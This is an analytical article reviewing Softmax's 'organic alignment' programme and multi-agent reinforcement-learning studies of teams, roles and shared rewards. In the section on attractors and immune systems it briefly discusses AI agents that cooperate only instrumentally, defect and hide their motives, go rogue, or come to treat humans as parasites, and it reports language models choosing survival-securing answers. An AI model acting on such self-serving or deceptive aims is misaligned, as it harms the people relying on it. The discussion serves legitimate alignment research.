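The measure therefore favours agents that adapt to their partners, which is a large part of what Softmax means by a good teammate. But a specialist can also score well just because its speciality is rare. New policies start in the league's qualifying pool, and those that pass a threshold move up to a competition pool. The replacements there are probably better, so a policy's VORP may fall after promotion even if it plays as before.

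VORP resembles the difference reward, except that it replaces the agent with a typical member of the pool instead of removing it. Both require a predefined group objective, which Softmax supplies in this league. A high VORP therefore shows that an agent helps its team reach that goal, but not that the agents developed the goal or would pursue it without the reward. Softmax says that current tasks have agents align around fixed goals, and that it wants later ones to require them "to develop shared goals" and eventually to align around shared values.

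### The published evidence

The April 2025 forum post about stable roles, by a researcher whom Softmax had funded, does not specify the number of agents, their rewards, how stability was measured, or whether the same roles returned after a restart or the loss of an agent. If the simulations used Metta's reward sharing, the agents could have cooperated stably just because they were rewarded for it.

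More than a year later, the company's own listings do little to fill these gaps. No title or summary in Softmax's *Essays and research* reports an experimental result. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 talk, *Scaling Up Organic Alignment*, described as a "technical overview of how Softmax uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation", and a December 2025 podcast on multi-agent simulations and theory of mind. Neither description contains figures.

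Softmax's homepage, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, shows a ranking for a game called Crewrift, in which the top five pairs of a person and a coding agent have scores from 86.7 to 94.2. The ranking may be only an illustration, because at least one of these pairs also appears in the homepage's instructions for new users. Even a real ranking of this kind would measure how well the participants play without showing what their goals are.

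In an April 2026 essay, Agarwal describes informal observations of how language models answer a question from an online poll, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise only those who pressed red live. Agarwal reports that models answering quickly often lean towards blue, while models that reason at length more often choose red, because red guarantees their own survival. Agarwal warns that the pattern isn't conclusive, since small changes in wording can alter the answers.

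Agarwal therefore proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which would train models in worlds where trust, bargaining and reputation have real consequences. It would reward agents for reasoning well about other reasoners and for staying in cooperative equilibria. Agarwal compares this to how language models learned to program. They had read plenty of code, but they became much better programmers when developers trained them on problems where a computer could check the answer. Similarly, a model that has only read about cooperation may need to practice it.

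Agents could succeed at this without adopting a group goal. If everyone else presses blue, an agent that cares only about its own survival loses nothing by pressing blue too. The hard part is being confident that enough others will press it. Training might give agents that confidence, and they would then cooperate without caring about anyone else. To test for a group goal, a researcher would have to put them in a situation where an agent does worse by cooperating, even with reliable partners.

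Two more essays, by David Bloomin and Emmett Shear, appeared in October 2026. According to Softmax's summaries, *Origins of Trust* is about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches and their assumptions, funders and weakest points. Neither summary mentions new simulations.

Softmax has replaced CoGames, the software behind its first league, with Coworld, according to the package notice for *cogames* (2026), released by the end of May. Softmax moved some of the old code into the Metta software, but left out the commands for playing and training and the built-in settings for Cogs vs Clips because, it says, they depended on infrastructure that no longer exists. Anyone checking a claim about agents in the original game must therefore use older copies of the code.

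Softmax's *What is a Coworld?* defines a Coworld as a game packaged with its players so that the company's platform can run it in a league. Softmax's *Coworld* describes a cycle in which users run a match, inspect what happened, improve a player and run the match again. A player can call a language model, and some matches mix people with programs. Users can train a player by reinforcement learning or have a coding agent rewrite its program, instructions or memory between matches. If such players cooperate better over time, it may be because a person or a coding agent noticed a problem and fixed it. That would tell us little about whether agents come to share goals by interacting.

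Coworld has tools that could support better evidence. Users can download replays, publish comparable statistics on behaviour and calculate how many matches they need to compare two versions of a player. Outsiders could use the replays and statistics to check whether a player keeps the same role across opponents and matches.

Softmax has changed how it describes its aim. In its 2025 mission statement, the company described members of a group taking on an overarching shared goal. On its homepage in late 2026, it said it wanted to study how agents learn "when and how to share goals", which leaves open whether they will. In its documentation, Softmax asks only how agents learn to cooperate, specialise and form effective groups. Agents in a simulation could learn to do all three without any of them adopting a group goal.

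### Cells, cancer and policing

Much of the theory's appeal comes from biology. Softmax calls organic alignment the form of alignment evolution has found most often for living things. A forum critic considered this weak evidence because evolution cannot design a system from the top down, so its failure to use central design doesn't show that central design works badly.

The cells of a body also have an advantage over most groups because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but copies of its genes can reach that generation through eggs or sperm. Natural selection can therefore favour genes that make a liver cell work for the rest of the body, or even die for it. Relatedness between the cells is close to 1, so under Hamilton's rule selection favours any sacrifice that benefits the other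 cells more than it harms the cell making it.

In the river example, this corresponds to a sharing weight of 1, where both agents receive the group's total reward. The body is thus a model of a group whose members' interests already coincide almost completely. It shows how far specialisation can go in such a group, but not that individuals with separate interests will come to share a goal because they depend on one another. Identical genes unite cells because selection acts on all the copies together. Shared network weights do not have this effect, since the chess program that plays against itself uses the same weights for both sides and each side still tries to win.

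The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* may be a closer parallel to agents that meet as strangers. Its cells live separately in the soil until food runs out. Thousands of them then gather into one body, in which about a fifth die to form a stalk that lifts the others up as spores. Because the cells come from different places, they can be genetically different, and some strains contribute less than their share of cells to the stalk. These cheating strains can spread when unrelated strains mix often, even though the group depends on cooperation to survive. When cells mostly join their own relatives, cheating gives a strain no advantage because it mostly exploits its own cells.

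Even a body's cells do not stay identical. They pick up mutations as they divide, and some mutations make a cell multiply at the expense of its neighbours, which can lead to cancer. Bodies have several defences. The protein p53, for example, can stop a damaged cell from dividing or trigger its death, and immune cells destroy some abnormal cells. Each new body also grows from a single egg cell, so its cells start out nearly uniform. The cells' "shared goal" therefore depends on common descent and constant enforcement. This enforcement often fails. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one person in five develops cancer.

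Biologists call the suppression of cheats within a group "policing", and it can serve the interests of the individuals who do it. Honey-bee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. A worker's relatedness is ¼ to a son of the queen, ⅜ to a full sister's son and ⅛ to a half-sister's son. The queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters, and a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Eating other workers' eggs therefore makes room for closer relatives. This relatedness is enough to explain why the behaviour evolved, even though it looks like loyalty to the colony.

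### Shared attractors and immune systems

One forum critic mainly asked whether organic alignment would make agents adopt cooperative values deeply or only instrumentally. An agent that cooperates instrumentally helps others only as long as doing so benefits it. For example, a Miner in CogsGuard might supply its team reliably for a thousand matches, then stop as soon as it could get more reward by hoarding.

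The critic offered a speculative argument on Softmax's behalf. If training puts less direct pressure on an AI to appear aligned, its apparent alignment is better evidence of real alignment. For example, an agent's helping others is better evidence if it was never rewarded for helping. But this argument doesn't apply to the Alignment League or to relatives in Metta, where cooperation directly raises an agent's reward or score.

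In an exchange on Twitter, Shear answered with the idea of a shared attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to return to, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The sides of the bowl correspond to the attractor's basin, the set of states from which the system returns. Shear argued that if agents are in the basin of a shared attractor, getting smarter helps them stay aligned. But every agent has to keep aligning itself constantly, and any step can be a mistake. Organic alignment therefore tends to fail as a body does when it develops cancer, rather than through something like a coup, as hierarchical alignment does.

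This doesn't settle whether cooperation is deep or instrumental, since a group of purely selfish agents can also return to a cooperative equilibrium after a disturbance. Intelligence would help such agents cooperate while cooperation benefited them and notice when it no longer did. The critic added that conventional alignment researchers also look for such a basin, so Softmax would need to show that its basin is larger or easier to reach.

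The critic also asked whether the attractor would survive if attack were much easier than defence. Suppose a raid in Metta uses 1 unit of energy and steals 10, while keeping a shield up uses 15. Shielding then takes more energy than a raid would steal, but agents without shields are easy to raid. A few raiders could live off a large group of sharers, however well the sharers get along.

Shear replied that a large organically aligned system needs an immune system as well as members that try to stay aligned and are good at it. He also called endless growth a form of cancer, so an AI trying to take over everything would already have a cancerous goal. The critic was not reassured, because the immune system will offer only a false sense of security if attackers have too great an advantage. Recognizing that a goal is cancerous also doesn't give the rest of the group the power to stop the AI.

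Agarwal argues that a world of many limited agents, held in check by reputation, audits and institutions, may still be safer than one very powerful AI that developers must align correctly on the first attempt. This depends on failures staying local. Evolution could improve the body's defences over many generations because a fatal cancer normally dies with its host. If one rogue agent can bring down the whole group, adding more agents only makes that failure more likely.

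Other commenters worried about groups that hold together well. Human societies that align organically have produced leaders like Stalin and Mao. A group of AIs might also come to treat humans as parasites instead of useful members. This worry is hard to dismiss under Softmax's theory, in which shared goals come from mutual dependence. Humans depend on capable AIs more and more, but the AIs might eventually need humans very little.

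The commenter who raised these risks in 2025 found no Softmax material that addressed them. In an essay a year later, Agarwal acknowledged that multicellular life and human societies have a "blotted" record, which includes cancer, slavery and factory farming. Agarwal added that AI agents might learn to defect and hide their motives faster than living things did, and could lock themselves into group dynamics that are harder to steer. Agarwal argued for going ahead because a world of many interacting AIs may be coming anyway.

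## Roles in games with a team reward

Softmax has published few results, but other researchers have trained teams on a shared reward for years and recorded what the members do. The designers of these games assign the group goal from the start. The open questions are which roles the agents work out to reach it and how much of that division of roles the designers supplied.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known of these experiments comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated yard with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. At each step, every hider gets a reward of 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite. During the first 40 per cent of a game, the seekers cannot move and no agent gets a reward,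 so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents lose 10 for straying far outside the yard, but they get no reward for touching objects.

All the agents shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations, including which team it was on. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more experience.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place to make a shelter. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after about 110 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the yard and lock them there. The researchers expected no further stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent push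 itself along while standing on a box it was gripping. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues tracked these changes by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and counting how many the agents locked. They also saw hiders each bring a box to the building site. During preparation, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

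This shows that hiders divide the work, but it is weaker evidence of roles, because two hiders that each carry a box are doing the same job. The counts are also team totals, so we cannot tell from them whether one hider regularly handles the ramps while another builds.

### Simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained 32 players for two-against-two soccer. Each player had its own network and learned separately. Each training match used four players drawn at random, so no player could rely on a familiar partner.

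Players gained reward when their team scored and lost it when their team conceded, but they also got small rewards for running towards the ball and for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal. The weights on these four parts evolved during training. A player whose expected win rate against another fell below 47 per cent could inherit the stronger player's network and reward weights, with some random changes. Because players won or lost as a team, this selection favoured reward weights that helped the team win. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell. The designer here assigns a group goal in another way, by choosing the test of success and letting selection adjust the rewards.

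Early on, both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also altered part of what a player observed, such as its teammate's position, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The teammate's position came to affect the player's actions more than either opponent's position did. In another test, they gave a player the ball, put two opponents in front of it and placed a teammate to the left or right. Over 100 trials on each side, an early version of the player completed 0 passes to the left and 31 to the right, while a later version completed 76 and 56.

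These checks are better evidence of cooperation than the box counts, because they show a player adapting to its partner. But they don't require lasting roles, since either player can pass when it has the ball and receive when it doesn't.

### Why one score teaches each member little

Suppose two hiders shut themselves in a good shelter and the third wanders into view. All three get −1, so learning makes the two careful hiders a little less likely to shelter again. The fifty pairs that played the river game for one total reward had the same difficulty. Researchers call working out who deserves the reward *credit assignment*. According to *COSAC* (2026), a shared reward does not settle this, because many ways of dividing the credit fit the same score. A designer can add individual rewards to make a team reward but, as *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*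 (2026) points out, cannot recover them from the total.

Poor credit assignment can also leave an agent idle. Liu and colleagues describe cases in which one agent learns a reasonable policy before its teammate does. When the teammate then tries new actions, it mostly gets in the way and lowers the team's score, which discourages it from exploring.

The difference reward deals with this by changing what each agent receives. Other methods, which *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) summarises, keep the team reward and divide the credit inside the learning algorithm. COMA trains a critic to estimate the team's return Q for any joint action. It then compares the action that agent i took with the average over the actions i might have taken, while the others' actions stay fixed:

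A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a_i′) Q(s, a_i′, a_₋i)

The sum runs over all of i's possible actions a_i′. If the critic is accurate, the wandering hider gets a negative A_i, and the two in the shelter don't, as long as neither had a better action available.

QMIX, another popular method, gives each agent an estimate of how good its actions are. A mixing network combines these into an estimate for the team, constrained so that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick its highest-rated action, and together these make up the team's highest-rated joint action.

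Teams could often do without such methods. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested PPO, a general-purpose learning method that keeps each update to the policy small. One test used small battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. The agents shared a network and a reward. In the main version, a critic received extra information about the whole battle during training, but no component divided the credit among the agents.

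PPO won at least as often as QMIX on most of the 23 maps. With the same amount of experience, it matched or beat RODE, a method that learns roles, on 10 of 14 maps. A version of PPO whose critic received only the agent's own observations did about as well on nearly every map. So a team reward can be enough even when it is a weak signal, at least for teams of this size with millions of steps of practice. But *LangMARL* (2026) reports that agents trained through written feedback did clearly worse in two games when they had only the shared reward.

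### Building roles in

Agents that train together on one reward often end up behaving alike. In *The Emergence of Individuality*, Jiang and Lu (2020) give the example of two cameras that earn a point for each target they capture. Both learn to follow the slow, nearby target, so neither gets much practice following the other target. Several researchers have therefore modified the training to encourage agents to behave differently from one another.

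In ROMA, a "role encoder" turns each agent's observation at each step into a probability distribution over points in a three-dimensional space, and the agent's role is a point drawn from that distribution. A second network turns the point into the weights of the agent's own decision network, so agents with nearby roles act alike. A QMIX-style mixing network then combines the agents' action-value estimates, and the whole system learns from the team reward.

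The term that keeps roles recognisable over time does not produce useful roles on its own, so Wang and colleagues add another. It compares every pair of agents and requires either that their roles match or that their behaviour differs, while keeping the number of differing pairs small. This should produce a few distinct groups of agents.

In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the agents' roles first depended on their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. Later the roles depended on health, with the healthiest Marines moving forward to draw fire away from the injured. These roles are useful, but they change within a single battle. A healthy Marine and an injured one would presumably swap roles if they swapped health, so the behaviour is closer to one policy adapting to different situations than to lasting specialisation.

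On a harder map, MMM2, the team has one Medivac, which can heal, two Marauders and seven Marines. The Medivac's role separated from the others first, and the team began to win. It won more often once the Marauders' and Marines' roles had also separated. Without the two extra terms, ROMA never won on this map, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the team needs specialised roles to improve. But PPO, which has no role network, won about 91 per cent of its battles on MMM2 after long training in Yu and colleagues' tests. With only as much experience as RODE, it won about 52 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for RODE. Building in roles may therefore speed up learning without being necessary for success. The PPO agents may also have specialised, since the game had already assigned them different types of unit.

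Jiang and Lu instead change the reward. They train a classifier to guess, from an observation, which agent is having it, and they pay each agent for being recognisable:

r + αp(i | o_i)

Here r is the team reward, p(i | o_i) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent, i, given o_i, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four agents start in the middle of a maze with four rooms. If they all behave alike, the classifier gives each a probability of ¼ everywhere, so the bonus doesn't favor any room. If one agent visits the left room more often by chance, the classifier starts to associate that room with it, and it gets a larger bonus for going left than the others do. It then goes left more often, which strengthens the association and widens the difference between the agents.

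The differences between agents may be tiny at first, so Jiang and Lu also train the classifier to make confident guesses and to give similar answers for observations close together on one agent's path. With these additions, the method worked almost as well when all agents started with identical weights. In the maze, where the team reward was the number of dots eaten, three of the four QMIX agents went to the same room. With the bonus, each of the four agents went to a different room.

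In a second task, four firefighters shared a tank with four units of water. Without the bonus, they put out about four nearby fires and ran out of water. In the best version with the bonus, two pumped water from the river while the other two fought fires in different places.

The content of these roles emerged from learning, since nobody specified that a firefighter should pump water, or which firefighter should do it. But the designers created the pressure to differ by adding the bonus. The bonus would also reward an agent for standing in a corner of its own, and only the team reward makes the differences useful. Jiang and Lu found that too large a bonus hurts performance, and in two larger games they reduced it to zero during training. Any roles that last after that must be sustained by something else, most likely the team reward.

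Some team rewards favour specialists without such help, and *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) identifies which ones do. Suppose two agents each divide an hour between cooking and cleaning, and the team's score is the lower of the two jobs' scores. If a job's score is the longest time any one agent spent on it, two agents that split their hour evenly score ½, while two specialists, one on each job, score 1. If a job's score is the agents' combined time, both arrangements score 1, so specialising brings no gain. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) argues that the setting matters too, and that specialists are most useful where a bottleneck, such as a single stove, stops agents from doing the whole task side by side.

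### Who leads when three agents push a box

A more recent study looks for leaders and followers that nobody built in. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents, each with its own network, to push a box past obstacles to a target. They then measured how strongly each agent's action a depended on another agent's state o, meaning its position and velocity. An agent's score is how much the others depend on it, minus how much it depends on them:

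D_i = Σ (|∂a_j/∂o_i| − |∂a_i/∂o_j|), summed over the other agents j

The agent with the highest score counts as the leader. In one run, the agent that started nearest the box led while the team pushed straight ahead. The agent that started on the right took over when the box had to go between two obstacles and turn left. The first agent led again on the final stretch. When the target was on the other side, the agent that started on the left led the turn.

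The finding that the leader changes with the task is informative. The claim that hierarchies emerge is much less informative, because the three scores always add up to zero and any inequality counts as a hierarchy. Three untrained networks with random weights would almost certainly have a hierarchy too, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with untrained networks. High dependence also does not necessarily mean leadership. The penalty for a collision is 50 points, so agents may watch a teammate mainly to avoid hitting it.

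In six runs of the first layout with different random starts, one agent led throughout in three runs, and the lead changed hands in the other three. So the task and the reward did not determine which kind of hierarchy formed.

The "joint objective" is also less shared than the title suggests. The reward for reaching the target is 1,000, but an agent gets 50 for pushing the box, while the distance reward for moving it all the way to the target totals only about 83. Chen and colleagues say they designed the reward to encourage individual behaviour. In a related study, *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) find stable hierarchies among agents that inherit abilities with large mutations, but those agents follow fixed rules and do not learn.

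### Roles without an origin for the goal

A high team score can come from agents that ignore each other. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a pair that did well in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, but each agent could also deliver dishes there alone. In a kitchen that forced them to rely on each other, neither could deliver anything without its partner. Running each agent alone is a simple way to test whether a team's success depends on its members helping each other.

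With checks like this, team games can show that agents discover ways of dividing work that nobody described to them. They can also show which rewards and environments favour specialists. However, locking the ramps and fetching water were new ways to pursue a goal that was part of the reward from the first game.

ROMA describes a case of self-sacrifice on a StarCraft map where the enemy has Banelings, which explode and damage everything nearby. Two of the team's Zealots walk forward one after the other and die, while the rest keep their distance until all the Banelings have exploded. Because the agents share a team reward, what the team earns after a Zealot dies still counts in favour of the actions that led to its death. The Zealot therefore loses no reward by dying, as long as its death helps the team. The sacrifice would be strong evidence of an adopted group goal if each Zealot were rewarded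 only for its own survival.

To test whether agents pursue a good result for the group for any reason besides the team reward, a researcher has to remove that reward. Cooperation may then disappear. In *s³* (2026), language-model agents learned to share information under a team reward but stopped when each was rewarded only for its own answer.

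## Cleaners and harvesters in shared-resource worlds

In the grid worlds Cleanup and Commons Harvest, each agent earns reward only for the apples it picks, but nobody gets many apples unless some agents clean a river (in Cleanup) or leave fruit on the trees (in Commons Harvest). Selfish learners usually ruin the resource, and researchers have found several ways to prevent this. What we can learn about group goals from each method depends on what agents earn for cleaning or holding back.

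### Dilemmas that unfold over time

The textbook social dilemma is a single choice between cooperating and defecting. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that real dilemmas take longer: a fishing crew overfishes through hundreds of small decisions, and it has to learn how to fish as well as how much. The paper therefore treats cooperation as a property of a whole policy, and classifies policies as cooperative or defecting by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. A world is a *sequential social dilemma* if the long-run returns of these policies have the structure of a social dilemma.

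Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to groups of any size. Let R_c(n) and R_d(n) be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when n of the N agents cooperate. Agents must do better when all cooperate than when none do:

R_c(N) > R_d(0)

Agents must also earn more when all cooperate than a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Finally, defectors must earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate (the "fear" condition), when many do ("greed"), or in both cases.

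In one of Leibo and colleagues' two games, a pair of agents gathers apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while but earns no reward itself. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. In the other game, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Larger neural networks made the gatherers more aggressive and the wolves more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. So whether a group cooperates can depend on which behaviour is easier to learn, as well as on the rewards.

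### The river and the orchard

In Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, five agents share an apple field and a river some distance away. Each apple gives a reward of 1. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Each game starts with the river so dirty that no apples grow, so at least one agent has to clean it before any can collect apples. Agents that stay in the field while others clean get first pick of the apples.

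Commons Harvest builds on *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Here the apples are present from the start, but a picked apple regrows only if others remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per time step is 5 per cent with three or more apples within two squares, 2 per cent with two, and 0.5 per cent with one. In a game of 1,000 steps, an apple picked from a full patch therefore takes 20 steps to regrow on average, and one picked near a single remaining apple takes 200. Once an agent picks the last apple in an area, no more grow there. In both worlds, agents can also fine one another, which reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

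*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both worlds to run much faster and trained agents with different degrees of reward sharing. As in the two-agent river game, w is the weight of another agent's reward relative to an agent's own.

| Sharing weight w | Mean return, Cleanup | Mean return, open Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 | 67 |
| ¼ | 1,260 | 70 |
| ½ | 1,780 | 283 |
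| ¾ | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (team reward) | 970 | 420 |

Selfish agents earned nothing in Cleanup. In this version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone gains nothing. Agents whose reward included a quarter of the others' rewards kept the river clean. Their score rose further at one half but fell with a full team reward, probably because of the credit-assignment problem. In Commons Harvest, including a quarter of the others' rewards made almost no difference. One greedy agent can do severe damage there by taking the last apple in a patch, however careful the others are.

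In their main comparisons, Guo, Shi and colleagues had all agents share one network, which can make it harder for them to divide the work. The shared network cannot be the whole explanation, because Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents learned separately and also failed to sustain cooperation.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues kept the apples but changed how agents experience the results. They borrowed a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and may also dislike earning more. Agent i's reward becomes

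u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is the ordinary reward, and e_i is a running total of that reward in which older rewards count for less. The sums run over the other agents j. The number α sets the strength of what the researchers loosely call envy, and β sets the strength of what they loosely call guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

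Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 0. A guilt penalty would reduce the rich agent's reward by 0.05 × 40/4 = 0.5 in that step, while an envy penalty would reduce a poor agent's reward by 5 × 10/4 = 12.5.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned much more than selfish ones, with two agents consistently removing large amounts of waste. Envy did not help, because fining free-riders does not remove waste. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, since it fined agents that picked too much. The fines also destroyed a large part of the group's reward.

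Guilt and envy both seem to work by giving agents early feedback. The damage from overpicking may not appear for hundreds of steps, but guilt or a fine follows almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared.

The guilty cleaners' reward had changed, so they were not giving up reward for the group. If its own apple count stays the same, a guilty agent gets more reward when poorer agents catch up, and cleaning is a quick way to help them do so. But this change rewards equality, so there is no guilt when every agent goes without apples.

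The envious agents are further from sharing a group goal. If an envious agent's own apples stay the same, its reward falls when richer agents earn more. Its attempts to reduce their earnings preserve the orchard only as a side effect. However, Hughes and colleagues tested many strengths of guilt and envy and reported the ones that worked best, so a group objective guided the choice of rewards even though the envious agents' own rewards partly oppose it.

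A side experiment with two isolated rooms shows that behaviour can mislead an observer who doesn't know the reward function. One agent had all the apples and could press a button to send any uneaten ones to the other room. The agent there could not repay it. Selfish agents kept the apples, while guilty agents often pressed the button. Someone who counted only apples might conclude that the guilty agents had adopted a group goal, but they were reducing a penalty in their own reward.

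### Reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward that depends on neither equality nor the group's total. Agent k earns it by affecting what other agents do:

c_k = Σ D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)], summed over the other agents j

The first term gives the probabilities of agent j's actions after what k actually did. The second gives their average over everything k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. Suppose j goes left or right equally often on average, but goes right 90 per cent of the time after k's actual move. Agent k then earns about 0.37. If j ignores k, k earns 0.

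Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the influence reward with five agents. In the first, only some agents got the reward, and the training program computed it from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents could send symbols with no fixed meaning and earned the reward for messages that changed what others did. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and estimated its own influence.

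| Training | Group reward, Cleanup | Group reward, Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by the agent | 392 | 588 |

These scores are for the best training settings the researchers found, and they exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Groups in those runs scored very well because one agent's failure to learn left fewer harvesters, which made the orchard easier to preserve.

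In one Cleanup group, only one agent had the influence reward. It learned to walk when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise, so agents that could not see the apples could learn from its movements whether any had grown. This signal was useful to the other agents, and their reactions to it earned the first agent its influence reward.

In another test, a box trapped one agent, while a second could either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. After training, selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs. This is not evidence that they had adopted a group goal, because their influence reward jumped when the box opened. A trapped agent can do very little, so releasing it greatly changes its behaviour. Trapping a free agent could presumably earn influence reward too. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge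 that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways.

The extra apples were therefore a side effect of changing the agents' individual rewards, although the researchers chose the training settings based on how much the group earned.

### Paying the cleaners

Another solution is for the agents that benefit from cleaning to give some of their reward to the cleaners. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two games simpler than Cleanup. In the first, each of 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid repeatedly chooses to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunting earns more than foraging but requires several neighbours to hunt as well. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing directly, but without cleaners, waste reduces everyone's reward, and without soldiers, attackers may steal it. Selfish agents all became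 foragers.

Yaman and colleagues then gave the group a norm, a table that sets how much reward an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in another. These payments move reward between agents without changing the total. In one norm for a world with heavy waste, hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

Under this norm, a selfish agent can do well by cleaning. A successful hunter earns 6, so a cleaner surrounded by eight of them gets 4.80, and each of those hunters keeps 5.40 if it shares its reward with no other cleaner. If the cleaner hunted instead and nobody else nearby cleaned, waste could build up to 6 and cancel the hunters' entire reward.

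The agents could change roles at every step, but they settled into stable roles. Groups with sanctions also earned more than groups of "altruists", whose members tried to maximise their neighbours' rewards. The method was less reliable in the second game, in which herders share a pasture. When the search for norms favoured simple tables, only 4 of 30 attempts in one version of the game and 7 of 30 in another produced a norm that preserved the grass.

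The cleaners here are paid, but the agents around them do not choose to pay, because the norm makes every transfer automatic. The payments are decentralised in that neighbours make them, but the designers built the group goal into the search for norms, which sets the amounts. The search starts with a random table, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the group's average reward improves by more than any added penalty for complexity. Yaman and colleagues consider the group goal essential to this search, since norms selected for each individual's benefit could not make agents take unpaid roles.

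### Three eaters, three cleaners and a bystander

Agents with a team reward don't need such incentives, and they can divide the labour very unequally. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that received a share of the others' rewards. In every Cleanup group of these agents that earned more than 20 in total, at least one agent's own reward from apples, after fines, was zero or less.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, from August 2026, found an even sharper split among seven language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The models could not play at all before training. One faced west and fired its cleaning beam into the sand, although the nearest dirt was to the north. The researchers therefore gave the models a menu of currently possible actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and let ordinary software work out the steps. Every agent used the same frozen language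 model with its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights.

The reward for each game was the total number of apples that all seven agents ate. In each training round, the team played four games, and every agent received the same learning signal for a given game:

A = (R − μ)/σ

R is the team's total in that game, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals over the four games. If the totals were 80, 90, 90 and 100, the last game would have a signal of about +1.41. An agent that had cleaned throughout that game would become more likely to clean again, and one that had eaten would become more likely to eat again.

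After training, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. Nobody had told the agents which roles to take, but the team reward gave them a group goal. Each apple an eater picked counted equally for the cleaners, so they lost nothing by going without. The team reward therefore removed the social dilemma that the study describes in Cleanup, in which some agents must forgo eating.

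The study calls the seventh agent a "helper" but gives no evidence that it helped. Training may not have corrected the agent's idleness because it made little difference to the team's total. An easy check would be to remove the agent and see whether the team eats less.

The individual counts also call for caution. Three eaters with 57 to 60 apples each would have about 175 in total, but the study reports a team average of about 93 and doesn't explain the gap. It examined the roles in only one training run, so we don't know whether another run would produce the same split.

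Separate adapters seem to have mattered. When the researchers trained one adapter for all seven agents, the team averaged 0.1 apples. Its score sometimes rose to about 55 during training, then collapsed. But separate adapters were not enough on their own. When the models had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from game to game.

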